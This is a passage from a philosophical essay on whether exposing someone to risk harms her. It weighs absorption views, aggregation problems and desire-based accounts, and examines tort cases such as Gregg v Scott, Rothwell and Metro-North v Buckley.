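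Bowen's lightning example prompts the same intuition, so the intuition doesn't come from attending too closely to Threatener either. One hiker is on an exposed ridge and another is in a valley, where a strike is much less likely. Lightning strikes both and injures them equally. It would be bizarre to tell the hiker from the ridge that she had suffered the greater harm. According to Bowen, Finkelstein and Placani share the intuition in similar cases, although both believe that risk can be a harm. So they try to avoid the unequal totals instead of defending them.

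### Absorption

Finkelstein proposes that when the injury occurs, it absorbs the risk harm. If neither of Threatener's victims receives the shock, the first has suffered a harm of 50 and the second a harm of 25. If both receive it, each has suffered a total harm of 100.

Placani adopts the same idea and explains that it also deals with a regress. A danger often grows in stages. Suppose a climber's rope is fraying, and the chance that she will fall and break her leg rises from 10% to 20%, then to 30%, and so on up to 90% before the rope gives way. If the broken leg counts as 100 and every stage is a harm of its own, the nine stages add 450. But one could just as well divide the same few minutes into steps of 5%, and then the nineteen stages add 950. With fine enough steps, the total has no limit. If the broken leg absorbs every earlier stage, the climber's total is 100 however one divides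 up the time. (The regress returns if the rope holds, since there is then no broken leg to absorb the stages. A believer in risk harm could answer that only the highest risk counts, or that each stage counts in proportion to how long it lasts.)

Bowen accepts that absorption makes the two victims' totals equal, but points out that the same shock then makes them worse off by different amounts. The first victim is at 50 if the shock doesn't come and at 100 if it does, so it makes her worse off by 50. For the second, the figures are 25 and 100, so it makes her worse off by 75. Bowen takes the outcome harm to be just how much worse off the shock makes each victim, and it is implausible that a shock does less harm to someone because she was more likely to receive it.

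| How the harms are counted | Victim | Harm if the shock does not come | Harm if it does | What the shock adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added to injury | First (0.5) | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Risk added to injury | Second (0.25) | 25 | 125 | 100 |
| Injury absorbs risk | First (0.5) | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Injury absorbs risk | Second (0.25) | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Risk is not a harm | First (0.5) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
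| Risk is not a harm | Second (0.25) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

No choice of figures avoids the difficulty, because each victim's total harm is what she suffered before the shock plus what the shock adds. If the first victim suffered more than the second before the shock, then either the shock adds less harm for her or she ends up with more harm in total.

The unequal additions can affect whom someone ought to save. Suppose the random process has selected both victims for the shock and a technician has time to cut only one cable. If she saves the first victim, the harms total 50 + 100 = 150. If she saves the second, they total 100 + 25 = 125. By this count, she ought to save the second, and her only reason would be that the first victim was in greater danger a moment earlier. A defender of absorption might reply that by this point both victims are almost certain to receive the shock, so their risks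 are equal. But then each has already suffered a risk harm of nearly 100, so cutting a cable would hardly help either of them.

### Why the injury would absorb the risk

Bowen also asks what principle could justify absorption. If being at risk is a loss, it is unclear why the loss should last only when no injury follows. Placani calls the risk a "seed-harm" from which the outcome harm may grow, and a full-grown plant includes the seed it came from. Since the injury arose from the risk, it would be wrong to separate the two and add them up.

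The analogy shows that the risk and the outcome are connected, but a causal connection isn't usually a reason to count one loss instead of two. If a burglar breaks a window to get into a house and steals a painting, the broken window led to the theft, but the owner has still suffered two losses.

A better model for absorption might be a man who loses a finger in one accident and the rest of the same hand in another. His total loss is one hand, which already includes the finger. He also loses less in the second accident than someone with all five fingers would, so it isn't absurd in general for an earlier loss to reduce what a later one adds. This weakens Bowen's objection a little, because people can end up with equal losses even if the steps along the way were unequal.

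For the model to fit, though, being at risk would have to be part of being injured, as a finger is part of a hand. Putting risk and injury on a single scale would achieve this only by eliminating the harm Finkelstein set out to establish, which is the harm to a person who was at risk but escaped. Suppose a person with no chance of the shock is at 0, a person with a one-in-two chance is at 50, and a person who has received it is at 100. The injury then absorbs the risk because the victim has moved further along the scale. But once the danger has passed for someone who escapes, her chance of a shock is zero, so she should be back at 0 with no harm left over. The man with nine fingers is different because he doesn't get the finger back if the second accident never happens.

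Treating risk harm as expected harm creates a further difficulty if the expected harm includes the risk harm itself. With absorption, the first victim has a one-in-two chance of ending at 100 and a one-in-two chance of ending at 50, so her expected harm is 75, not 50. But if the risk is a harm of 75, she will end at either 100 or 75, and her expected harm is 87.5. Each correction requires another, and the figure approaches 100. The same happens to the second victim, and would happen with a one-in-a-million chance, so every risk would be as bad as the injury itself. If *p* is the probability of the injury, *L* the harm of the injury, and *r* the risk harm, then *r* = *pL* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and for any *p* above zero the only solution is *r* = *L*.

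Someone who thinks risk is itself a harm can stop this by counting only outcome harms when working out the size of a risk. That rule is sensible, but it gives injuries a special status that risk harms don't have, which is close to Perry's point about derived interests.

Bowen considers whether pre-emption could help, as when Ann shoots Beth but Anna would otherwise have shot her at the same moment. As with the two fires at B's house, it seems obvious that Ann did the full amount of harm, even though Beth would have suffered it anyway. Perhaps the shock likewise does 100 of harm to each victim, even though it leaves the first only 50 worse off and the second only 75, because each would otherwise have borne her risk harm.

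The counterfactual account of harm has trouble with such cases anyway, and Bowen doesn't press the point. He asks why the shock would pre-empt the risk harm, and doubts there is a good explanation. The timing suggests that he is right. Anna's bullet never leaves her gun, so there is only one wound to count. The victims of the shock have already been at risk by the time the current reaches them, and the current can't prevent what has already happened. To make the cases parallel, one would have to say that a person suffers the risk harm only if she escapes the shock. Her escape would then cause the harm, and nobody could say at noon whether she was suffering it, because that would depend on what happened at one o'clock.

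Placani's theory of dignity might seem to offer a neater answer. If a risk harms someone by treating her as a target, the injury needn't add a second insult, so she suffers a single harm to dignity whether or not the plan succeeds. Bowen replies that on this theory a greater risk would presumably be a greater insult. The first victim, who faced the greater risk, would then have suffered a worse insult than the second as well as the same burns, so their total harms would again be unequal.

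Someone who holds the dignity view could accept this. A slap in the face can be worse than an equally painful knock from a cupboard door, so if the shocks came with unequal insults, it isn't obviously wrong to say that one victim suffered more. But this reply doesn't apply to the hikers, because lightning doesn't insult anyone. It also leaves open whether the extra harm comes from the risk or from the contempt behind it.

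### A thousand people at 1%

Cases with two victims make absorption look more effective than it is. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a 1% risk of a loss of 100, and ten of them suffer the loss. The ten losses total 1,000. Each of the 1,000 people also has a risk harm of 1, which brings the total to 2,000. Absorption removes only the risk harms of the ten people who suffered the loss, so the total falls by 10, to 1,990.

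The effect depends on how widely the risk is spread. In every row of the next table, ten people each lose 100, and the risk harms total 1,000 before absorption.

| People exposed | Risk to each | Risk harm absorbed | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 500 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 10% | 100 | 1,900 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1,990 |

An official might have to choose between a policy that is certain to injure ten people and one that spreads the risk over 1,000 people and also injures ten. If she counted both the risk and the outcome, she would conclude that the second policy was nearly twice as harmful. Many people would prefer the second policy, because it is fairer to share a danger than to pick out ten people to suffer. Even people who give no weight to fairness would be surprised that it does almost double the harm with the same number of injuries.

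Absorption also revives the reference class problem for groups. In the hospital leak from the previous section, the total expected harm was 2,500 however one grouped the 100 patients. With absorption, the combined total depends on the grouping. If all 100 had a 0.25 risk, the 25 who fell ill absorb 25 each, or 625, and the total is 5,000 − 625, or 4,375. If one separates the carriers of the gene variant from the rest, the 18 carriers who fell ill absorb 60 each and the 7 others absorb 10 each, or 1,150 altogether, and the total is 3,850. With complete knowledge in a deterministic world, each of the 25 had a risk of one and everybody else had a risk of zero, so the total is 2,500. Each discovery would lower the leak's total harm, although the same people were ill all along.

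Whether the extra 990 in the factory example is an accounting mistake or reflects two real harms depends on where the figure of 1 for each person came from. It came from multiplying a loss of 100 by 0.01. The risk harms add up to 1,000 because they are the ten losses averaged over everyone who might have suffered them. The risk harms and the actual losses are therefore the same losses, counted before and after the outcomes are known. Adding them together is like an insurer setting aside 1,000 to cover ten expected claims, paying the claims out of that money, and then reporting a loss of 2,000.

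If all 1,000 people had heard about the danger and had each lost 1 through worry, the total really would be 2,000, and it would make no sense for the ten losses to absorb any of the harm from worry. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, accepts that being at risk can have bad effects, such as distress, but not that it is in itself a loss of well-being. Those effects are separate losses, so one can add them to injuries without counting anything twice.

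Officials who regulate dangerous activities face a similar choice. Suppose a filter costing the equivalent of 1,500 would remove a danger from the factory that nobody knows about. The filter would prevent ten losses worth 1,000 in total, so on the outcome-only view it costs more than it is worth. If the risk harms count too, it would prevent 1,990 of harm and the factory should install it. American agencies that regulate threats to life often assume that being at risk of death is a harm in addition to premature death. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, criticizes them for a related practice, giving weight to risk understood as a relative frequency. The US Supreme Court encouraged this practice in a 1980 case about benzene, but Adler argues that it has no normative basis and that regulators should abandon it.

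Someone who believes that risk and injury are both harms can still avoid double counting, but needs another way to measure the harm of being at risk. If safety is valuable apart from the injuries it prevents, there is no reason for that value to equal the expected injury. It might be a twentieth of that, or zero.

### What people want when they want to be safe

If Bowen is right that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid the outcome, then adding the harm of the risk to the harm of the outcome looks like double counting. Someone who wants to avoid the risk of a shock only because she doesn't want the shock has just one concern.

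The same point makes absorption hard to defend. The most natural reason for the injury to absorb the risk is that the person minded the risk only because of the injury, so once she is injured she has nothing further to complain of. But Bowen points out that if she minded it only for that reason, the risk didn't harm her in the case where she escaped injury either. If she minded the risk for its own sake, it is easier to see why it harmed her, but harder to see why an injury would cancel that harm, since she wanted to avoid the risk and, separately, the injury, and avoided neither.

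To show that the desire usually is derivative, Bowen imagines a woman called Bloggs, who would receive enough compensation for an injury to make her indifferent between being injured and compensated and not being injured. The compensation already accounts for any anxiety and any general dislike of gambling. Bloggs still wants not to be at risk of the injury. Bowen finds this desire very odd, and he suggests that it looks odd because the usual reason for it is missing. Most people's desire to avoid risk doesn't look odd, so it probably depends on that reason.

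The argument seems right about most people, though it is less decisive than the example of the ladder and the apple. Even odd desires count on a desire-based theory, whose appeal is that it doesn't prescribe what people should want. Bloggs's situation is also hard to imagine clearly. No sum of money would make most people indifferent to being shot, and someone who feels she would still mind Shooter's game may be failing to imagine the compensation, or may be objecting to Shooter. A simpler case is a motorist who gets home and discovers that her brakes had nearly failed. She will probably be shaken, but she will also feel relieved, and relief is an odd response to learning that one has suffered a loss.

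Perry's objection to preference accounts, that people can prefer almost anything, also affects the count of risk harms. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people near the factory don't mind the risk. Their risk harm is then zero, and the town's risk harms fall from 1,000 to 800. If those 200 people enjoyed the risk, and each gained 1 from it, the total would fall to 600. The factory would do less harm in a town of people who enjoy risk than in a town of cautious people, even with the same emissions and the same ten losses. This is consistent with a desire-based theory, but it means that the probability alone doesn't determine the size of a risk harm.

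Zhou's defence of the desire-based account covers only unwanted risks, so a person who doesn't mind a risk is not a counterexample to it. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Harm and risks of harm* (2022), argues that a person suffers harm if and only if she is worse off than before, and that how well off she is depends on her well-being. It defines the risk of an event as the probability that the event will happen. If well-being depends on desires, then exposure to an unwanted risk can be enough to make someone worse off.

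Perry uses the same baseline, so what divides him from Zhou is whether getting a risk one didn't want counts as a loss.

A defender of absorption can partly answer Bowen by measuring the outcome harm from the victim's condition before Threatener did anything. Bowen got his figures of 50 and 75 by comparing a victim who received the shock with the same victim at risk but unhurt. Measured from the earlier condition, both victims are 100 worse off after the shock, so in that sense the outcome harms are equal. This doesn't help the technician, who can still prevent 50 of harm by cutting one cable or 75 by cutting the other.

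Zhou treats the undesirable results of accepting risk harm as a less serious threat than the claim that risk harm doesn't exist. That seems right for the desire-based account. Anyone who ties well-being to desire already accepts that the same injury can harm two people differently, since losing a finger is worse for a pianist than for a singer. If the first victim strongly wanted, for its own sake, not to be in danger, then a slightly higher total harm for her is not much of a problem, and the account doesn't need absorption. The more serious question is whether many people have such a desire, and how strong it is.

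Bowen's example of Bloggs suggests measuring the harm of being at risk by asking what people would pay to avoid an exposure if they were certain to be fully compensated for any injury and for worry. Bowen would expect them to pay little or nothing. If each of the 1,000 people near the factory would still pay the equivalent of 0.05, the harm of being at risk would come to 50, and the total would be 1,050 without counting the ten losses twice.

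## What tort law requires and what that shows

Judges have been deciding negligence cases for about two hundred years, and they have hardly ever awarded money for a danger that came to nothing. Some people have sued over being put at risk, as they presumably would if risk were a loss, but they have usually lost. A defender of the outcome-only view can reasonably ask why courts so rarely compensate people for such dangers if the dangers really harm or wrong them.

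Tort law is the part of private law that deals with wrongs other than broken contracts. A victim who sues and wins usually receives damages, a sum meant to make up for her loss. Most accident cases fall under the tort of negligence. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2022) lists four things that an American claimant has to prove: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it by acting carelessly, that she suffered harm, and that his carelessness caused the harm. (This is Ronen Perry, not Stephen Perry.) English courts use much the same list, though they usually say "damage" instead of "harm".

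Damage is part of the tort of negligence, so a careless driver who misses everybody hasn't committed it. In a case that Adar and Perry cite, an American appeals court wrote that "speeding is wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* gives the example of two motorists who drive equally recklessly, but one is lucky and causes no damage. Both commit wrongs, but only the one who causes damage is liable.

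Target, then, could not sue Shooter for negligence. She couldn't sue for battery either, because nothing touched her, or for assault, because that tort requires the victim to expect an attack and she was asleep. A prosecutor could still charge Shooter with a crime, such as reckless endangerment in New York. So the law condemns what Shooter did but gives Target no claim of her own, which is very close to the outcome-only view of the case.

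### Lost chances of recovery

Courts have examined probability most closely in cases where a careless doctor reduced a patient's chance of getting better. These cases require a court to decide whether a chance is something a person can lose. They are not cases of pure risk, though, because the patients were already ill or injured and found out what had happened.

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy fell from a tree and broke his hip, and the hospital missed the fracture for five days. He was left with a permanent deformity, but the trial judge found a 75% probability that it would have developed even with prompt treatment. The judge awarded £150 for the five days of pain and £11,500 for the lost chance of avoiding the deformity, which was 25% of the £46,000 in full damages for the deformity. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overturned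 the £11,500 award.

The Lords reasoned that either enough blood vessels had survived the fall to save the joint or they had not. English courts decide questions about the past on the balance of probabilities, treating whatever is more likely than not as certain. The vessels had probably not survived, so in law the boy had no chance left when he reached the hospital. If the judge had put the chance at 51%, the hospital would have owed the whole £46,000.

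This is close to Stephen Perry's argument about reference classes. The 25% figure applied to a group of boys whose injuries doctors could not distinguish from this boy's, while his own hip was either beyond saving or not.

In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords had no single fact, like the state of the blood vessels, that could settle the matter. Dr Scott told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by about nine months. According to the statistics, the delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. Gregg lost by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even without the delay.

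Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought this indefensible. He pointed out that a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40% can win compensation, while one whose chance falls from 40% to nothing can't. In his view, both patients had lost something of value, which the doctor had a duty to protect.

Suppose that 100 patients are in Gregg's position, that surviving ten years is worth £100,000 to each, and that delay never helps anyone. The figures of 42% and 25% then divide them as follows:

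| Patients | What happens to them | Loss from the delay, each | Damages under the ordinary rule, each | Damages for a lost chance, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Survive despite the delay | £0 | £0 | £17,000 |
| 17 | Would have survived with prompt treatment, but do not | £100,000 | £0 | £17,000 |
| 58 | Would not have survived either way | £0 | £0 | £17,000 |
| All 100 | | £1.7 million in total | £0 in total | £1.7 million in total |

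The ordinary rule leaves 17 people with a large loss and no compensation, because none of them can show they are in the second row. Damages for a lost chance add up to the right total but pay too little to those 17 and too much to the other 83. Lord Nicholls accepted that this complaint was logically impeccable, but said that courts should sometimes get round a gap in the evidence when fairness requires it.

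The table also shows that one can support paying for lost chances without believing a chance has any value of its own. The payments could be the best available way to compensate for 17 real losses that nobody can trace to particular people. Adar and Perry report that some scholars understand these awards as a relaxed rule about causation, while others think they recognize a new kind of harm. Lord Nicholls took the second position, but his table of winners and losers would be the same under either view.

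Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, answered him with something like determinism. He said that the law treats the world as bound by causality, so that "everything has a determinate cause", and that courts deal with ignorance by deciding who has to prove what. But he mentioned cases in which courts do award damages for lost chances. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman won damages because the organizer of a beauty competition had deprived her of a chance to be among the winners. Lord Hoffmann noted that the law treats human choices as free, which might explain part of the difference, but he thought the real basis was more complicated and involved policy. Many of these cases concern money, and a chance of money can be a kind of property, like a lottery ticket.

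Baroness Hale, also in the majority, gave a less metaphysical argument. She observed that a doctor who fails to do what he should has nearly always reduced the patient's chances to some extent, since the purpose of doing it was to improve them. If a reduced chance counted as damage, there could be some liability in almost every case.

Gregg was still alive when the Lords gave judgment in 2005, nine years after his treatment began. Anyone who thinks he lost a 17-percentage-point chance of survival has to say whether he still had that loss then, and whether he would still have it if he reached the ten-year mark.

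### Asbestos and diseases that may never come

In October 2007 the House of Lords (2007) decided *Rothwell*, a group of cases about workers whose employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. The workers had developed pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques usually cause no symptoms and don't turn into anything worse, but they are a sign of exposure, which brings a risk of fatal disease. For about twenty years people with plaques had received compensation, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Pleural Plaques in the House of Lords*, and the Lords ended this.

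The workers had argued that the plaques, the risk of disease and the anxiety were together enough to sue over, even if each alone was too little. The legal scholar Stevens (2007), in *Johnston v NEI*, summarized the answer that none of them was an actionable injury and that adding them up didn't produce one. One worker had become clinically depressed on learning of his plaques. The Lords accepted that this was a real injury, but held that his employer could not reasonably have foreseen it.

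Lord Hope said that the workers' risk of disease came from the asbestos, not from the plaques. If the plaques had been an injury that might itself lead to cancer, a court could have included the risk of cancer in the damages, as courts regularly do. In *Gregg*, Lord Nicholls gave the example of a head injury that brings a 20% increased risk of epilepsy, which a court takes into account in setting the award.

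English courts generally settle damages once and for all, so a judge has to fix a single sum today by estimating what will happen later. Someone with a head injury can therefore receive money for epilepsy he may develop, and keep it even if he never has a seizure. This is better explained as compensation for the epilepsy, based on the best available forecast, than as payment for an unrealized risk. The court doesn't count the risk as a further loss.

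*Rothwell* was unpopular in places where many people had worked with asbestos. In *Pleural plaques* (2008), the Ministry of Justice asked the public how the government should respond. The government left the law of England and Wales as it was and offered £5,000 to people who had begun claims before the ruling. Scotland passed a law in 2009 that made plaques grounds for a claim, and Northern Ireland did the same in 2011. Even there, a worker with the same exposure and risk but no plaques can't sue.

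The Lords had come closest to calling risk a kind of damage a year earlier, in *Barker v Corus* (2006). Mesothelioma is a cancer that a single asbestos fibre can probably cause, so a worker who has had several employers can't prove whose fibre it was. Since *Fairchild* (2002), courts had made an exception and held each careless employer liable. Barker died of mesothelioma after being exposed to asbestos in two jobs and while self-employed. The Lords held that each employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk, and Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the damage was the creation of the risk.

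If a mesothelioma claim was worth £200,000 and one employer had contributed 20% of the risk, that employer owed £40,000 under *Barker*. If the other employers had gone out of business, the family received nothing more. Within three months of the decision, Parliament passed section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, which made every responsible employer in a mesothelioma case liable for the whole sum but allowed it to recover some of the money from the others.

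But *Barker* is weaker evidence for risk harm than it sounds, because Lord Hoffmann also said that the rule applied only once someone had contracted the disease. A colleague who had the same exposure but stayed well had no claim. If the risk itself had been the damage, there would have been no reason to wait for the cancer. The ruling makes more sense as a way of dividing liability for an injury when nobody can tell who caused it.

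### Medical monitoring in the United States

In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), 339 residents of a New Jersey town sued because chemicals from the township's landfill had contaminated their wells. None of them sought damages for an existing illness. A jury awarded them nearly $16 million, including about $8.2 million for regular medical tests. The state's supreme court let them keep the money for the tests but refused to compensate them for their increased risk of cancer.

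The court's reasoning gives the outcome-only view little support. The court accepted that an increased risk of disease from serious chemical exposure was an "injury" under the state law on suits against public bodies. It rejected the claim because nobody had quantified the risk and because it did not want courts to face vast numbers of claims about illnesses that might never occur. It also said that residents who later became ill could sue then.

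Ten years later, Michael Buckley's case reached the US Supreme Court. Metro-North, a commuter railway, had carelessly exposed him to asbestos over three years while he worked as a pipe fitter. He had no symptoms, but his experts put his added risk of dying of an asbestos disease at 1% to 5%. He sued under a federal law for railway workers, asking for damages for his fear of cancer and for the cost of future check-ups. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the Court rejected both claims. On check-ups, it objected mainly to paying a lump sum and didn't rule out every other arrangement. It pointed out that tens of millions of Americans might have been exposed to a toxic substance enough to justify monitoring. If all of them could sue, there might be less money for those who fell ill.

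States still disagree about medical monitoring. In 2009 the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a group of long-term smokers to seek the cost of chest scans if they could show some change in their bodies, even a subcellular one. Vermont created a right to monitoring by statute in 2022. In 2023 the supreme courts of New Hampshire and Delaware rejected such claims by people with no present physical injury.

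None of this requires anyone to accept that risk is itself a harm. A person who pays for a scan because of somebody else's carelessness has suffered an ordinary financial loss. Courts more consistently refuse claims for the risk alone. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court of Oregon dismissed a smoker's claim because the threat of future cancer was not an actual loss.

Some buyers of defective products have also sued because other cars or tyres of the same model failed, although their own worked. Scheuerman (2013), who argues against liability for exposure to risk, notes that such suits typically include no claim for distress. They are therefore closer than the asbestos cases to being claims for risk alone, and they have generally failed. But the buyers usually claimed that the product had lost value, which is again a claim about money.

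### The appeal to law

From cases like these one can build an argument for the outcome-only view:

1. Tort law is a long-standing practice whose purpose is to repair the wrongs that people do to one another.
2. Courts in many countries refuse to treat unrealized risk as something that needs repair.
3. The best explanation is that unrealized risk leaves nobody with a loss or a grievance.
4. So unrealized risk probably does not harm or wrong anyone.

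Judges hear people who believe they have been mistreated, and they have to give reasons that will also work in the next case. The distinction between causing harm and only risking it has lasted through two centuries of such cases, so it deserves some weight. Adar and Perry, who want to abolish the damage requirement, concede that it is nearly universal and that fault-based liability in France and Germany also depends on harm.

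*Unrealized Torts*, by the American tort scholars Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), gives the fullest defence of the requirement. It compares torts with crimes. Criminal courts punish incomplete or "inchoate" offences, such as attempted murder, but there are no inchoate torts. This would be puzzling if the point of tort law were to discourage dangerous behaviour, since penalising every dangerous act ought to work at least as well as awarding damages only for those that end badly. Goldberg and Zipursky think that tort law has a different purpose, which they call civil recourse. It gives people a way to respond through the courts to someone who has wronged them, and they have nothing to respond to until the wrong is complete.

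They also hold that the wrong of negligence is complete only when someone is injured, because the duty is to take care not to cause injury, and the law contains no separate duty to avoid creating risks. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by Friday and doesn't set out until Thursday night is in danger of breaking his promise. If the parcel arrives on time, he has kept his promise, and the customer has no complaint about the late start. Similarly, a driver who looks at her phone and hits nobody has come close to breaching her duty to pedestrians but has not breached it.

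Arthur Ripstein, a Canadian legal philosopher, argues from how courts award damages. Suppose a careless driver passes 100 pedestrians, exposing each to a one in 1,000 chance of an injury worth £50,000, and hits one of them. The expected harm to each was £50. A court will order the driver to pay £50,000 to the person he hit and nothing to the other 99. If the wrong were the risk, all 100 would have the same complaint, and £50 each would be closer to the right award. Ripstein concludes that the actual award makes sense only as repair for the injury, and that damages have no purpose where there is no loss. Handfield and Pisciotta dispute this, because on David McCarthy's theory a guarantee of payment for any injury already compensates for the risk.

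Ripstein's argument seems right as an account of damages, but it leaves open whether the driver owes the other 99 something else, such as an apology or a promise to put the phone away. That matters because the appeal to law is meant to show that the 99 have no grievance at all.

### Other reasons for the rule

The weakest step is the third, which assumes that courts refuse to compensate for risk because there is nothing to compensate. The judges in *Ayers* and *Buckley* gave other reasons, citing worries about speculative evidence and about how many people might sue.

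Those worries would be serious even if risk were a harm. Take again the factory that exposes 1,000 people to a 1% risk, and suppose that each injury costs £10,000 and each lawsuit £2,000. If people can sue only after an injury, ten lawsuits costing £20,000 deliver £100,000 in compensation. If everyone can sue for the risk, 1,000 lawsuits deliver the same £100,000, at £100 each, but cost £2 million. A legislator who was completely convinced by Finkelstein could still vote for the present rule. (A class action would be cheaper, though somebody would still have to establish how much risk each person had faced.)

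Practical considerations can also favour suing early. Miceli and Segerson (2001), in *Do Exposure Suits Produce a Race to File?*, point out that by the time a toxic substance makes people ill, the company responsible may have no money left to pay them. Allowing people to claim their expected losses at the time of exposure would solve this problem, but it might also encourage them to rush to court before the money ran out. Courts could decide when to compensate people for illness without deciding whether risk is a harm.

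A court's refusal to compensate for a risk isn't a reliable sign that the risk did no harm, even in *Rothwell*, where the Lords did say that the workers had suffered no damage. Lord Hoffmann described damage as being worse off, physically or economically, and symptomless plaques did not make anyone worse off in that sense. But in the same judgment the Lords refused to compensate for ordinary anxiety, and months of worrying about cancer are plainly harmful. The law also ignores many other setbacks, such as a broken heart or a defeat at tennis, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

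An even simpler problem is that people can't sue over a danger they know nothing about. No court has therefore ever had to decide a claim over a pure risk, meaning one that left the person both unhurt and unaware of it. Buckley knew that he had breathed asbestos, and he might still have developed cancer after the trial. When the judges told people like him to come back if they fell ill, they were deciding when to hear the claim. They did not have to consider the position of someone who had been exposed to a pure risk.

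Courts have also relaxed the ordinary rules when those rules seemed unfair. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could show that he was not responsible, even though one of them had only created a risk. *Fairchild* is similar. A defender of the damage requirement can fairly reply that both cases involved an actual injury, a damaged eye in one and a fatal cancer in the other. The courts relaxed the rules about who caused the injury, but they still required an injury. This is some evidence that judges regard damage as more than a convenient test, and it is probably the strongest support for the outcome-only view in the case law.

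### Torts without damage

Unlike negligence, some torts need no proof of material harm. Someone who walks across a field without permission commits trespass, even if he does no damage. Adar and Perry list battery, assault, libel and false imprisonment among the other torts of this kind. Where there has been no loss, the court can award nominal damages, a token sum that marks the breach of a right. History explains much of the difference. Most of these torts descend from an old form of action called trespass, which did not require damage, while negligence grew out of one that did.

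Some of these wrongs can happen without the victim's knowledge. If Shooter had kissed Target while she slept, that could have been a battery, and Target could have sued when she found out. English law also lets someone sue for false imprisonment even if he didn't know at the time that he was locked in. In these cases, as in Roulette, somebody does something to a person who suffers no material loss and doesn't know about it. So tort law does not support the general idea that one person can wrong another only by harming her.

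A defender of the outcome-only view could argue that because courts do recognize some harmless wrongs, it is more significant that they don't recognize this one. There may be a principle behind the distinction. A trespasser enters someone's land and a battery involves contact with someone's body, but Shooter's bullet never left the gun, so it reached neither.

That suggestion is reasonable, but it has a strange result. Target has a claim over the kiss and none over the revolver, yet it is hard to believe that she has less to complain about in the second case. Contract law doesn't fit the principle either. An employer can owe a worker the same duty of reasonable care under the employment contract as in tort, and a breach of contract is actionable as soon as it happens, even if it causes no loss. A worker whose employer carelessly exposed him to danger without hurting him might therefore win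 a nominal sum in contract and nothing in negligence. If the law reflected a moral truth about unrealized risk, his lawyer's choice of claim should not matter.

Adar and Perry argue that negligence law contradicts itself. Courts call carelessness a breach of duty, and the breach has to come before the harm, since it causes the harm. So carelessness must already be a wrong, yet the damage requirement rules out redress unless harm follows. They see two ways to resolve this. Courts could drop the duty of care, but then people would be free to endanger each other as long as they paid for any injuries, and damages would become a kind of price. Adar and Perry would rather drop the damage requirement and make careless endangerment actionable in itself.

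Goldberg and Zipursky have an answer to the charge of contradiction. If the duty is a duty not to injure people through carelessness, nobody breaches it until somebody gets hurt. Adar and Perry are right that negligence law has never imposed an absolute duty to avoid harm, but a duty not to injure carelessly isn't absolute. A driver who hits a child despite taking every precaution has not breached it. So the law can be consistent if this is what the duty requires. The two accounts of the duty are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first supposes that motorists have a duty to drive with reasonable care, which a reckless driver breaches even if he harms nobody. It later describes their duty as one not to harm people by faulty driving, which the same driver has not breached.

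A claim against the lucky driver fails whether the judge says that he breached no duty or that he breached one for which the court has no remedy. Defenders and critics of the outcome-only view disagree about which description is right for morality, and the damage requirement can't settle that. The judge who called speeding wrongful but not tortious evidently thought the driver had done something wrong, though he left open whether anyone in particular had a complaint.

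The reform that Adar and Perry propose also shows that the law could offer remedies for risk without treating risk as a harm. They call the idea that exposure to risk can by itself make someone worse off "highly dubious", and they would keep the rule that compensation requires an actual loss. But they want people in danger to have other remedies. Someone in Buckley's position could ask a court to order the railway to stop exposing him, or to award nominal or punitive damages. In some cases the court might make the railway hand over what it had saved by being careless. Adar and Perry believe that this would prevent injuries more directly than making some careless people pay afterwards as a warning to others. Whether or not they are right about that, they accept the outcome-only view's claim about harm and reject its claim about wronging.

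Stephen Perry would not have relied on the appeal to law either. He declined to infer from his argument about risk that negligence law should compensate only for harm. In *The Moral Foundations of Tort Law*, Perry (1992) had already distinguished the moral principles of repair from the institution that courts run, and he left open whether other aims, such as economic efficiency, qualify those principles in practice. A legislature could therefore agree with everything he says about risk and still make Metro-North pay Buckley, to make railways more careful. A court could also reject Buckley's claim because millions of others had been exposed, even if it believed that he suffered a real loss the moment he breathed the dust.

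## Whether paying only for actual harm can be a way of answering for risk

The argument from tort law assumes that when a court awards nothing to someone who was endangered but not hurt, she has received nothing for the risk. David McCarthy thinks this assumption is mistaken. He defends the Risk Thesis, which says that each person has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, and he argues that the law could compensate people for every risk they bear and still pay out only when somebody gets hurt.

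McCarthy needs such an account because of his general view of rights. If a man takes medicine from an absent neighbour's cupboard to save his own life, he acts permissibly but owes the neighbour for the medicine. Cases like this suggest that whoever infringes a right, even permissibly, has a duty to compensate. Combined with the Risk Thesis, that seems to imply that every driver owes something to every pedestrian he passes, yet nobody pays such debts. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) replies that this objection overlooks one way of paying them.

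### Three ways to pay for a risk

In McCarthy's sense, compensating someone for a risk means making her prospects as good as they would have been without it. If Beth exposes Adam to a one-in-ten risk of losing $100, his expected loss is $10.

Under the *direct payment* rule, Beth pays Adam $10 now, whatever happens later. This restores his prospects if he is risk-neutral about money, meaning he cares only about the average result.

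Under the *natural lottery* rule, Beth has to pay Adam $100 if the risk she imposed on him causes him to lose that amount, and nothing otherwise. Adam either keeps his $100 or has it replaced, so he ends up no worse off in either case. His prospects are therefore no worse than if Beth had left him alone.

| What Beth owes Adam | Adam's position if the loss comes | If it doesn't | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
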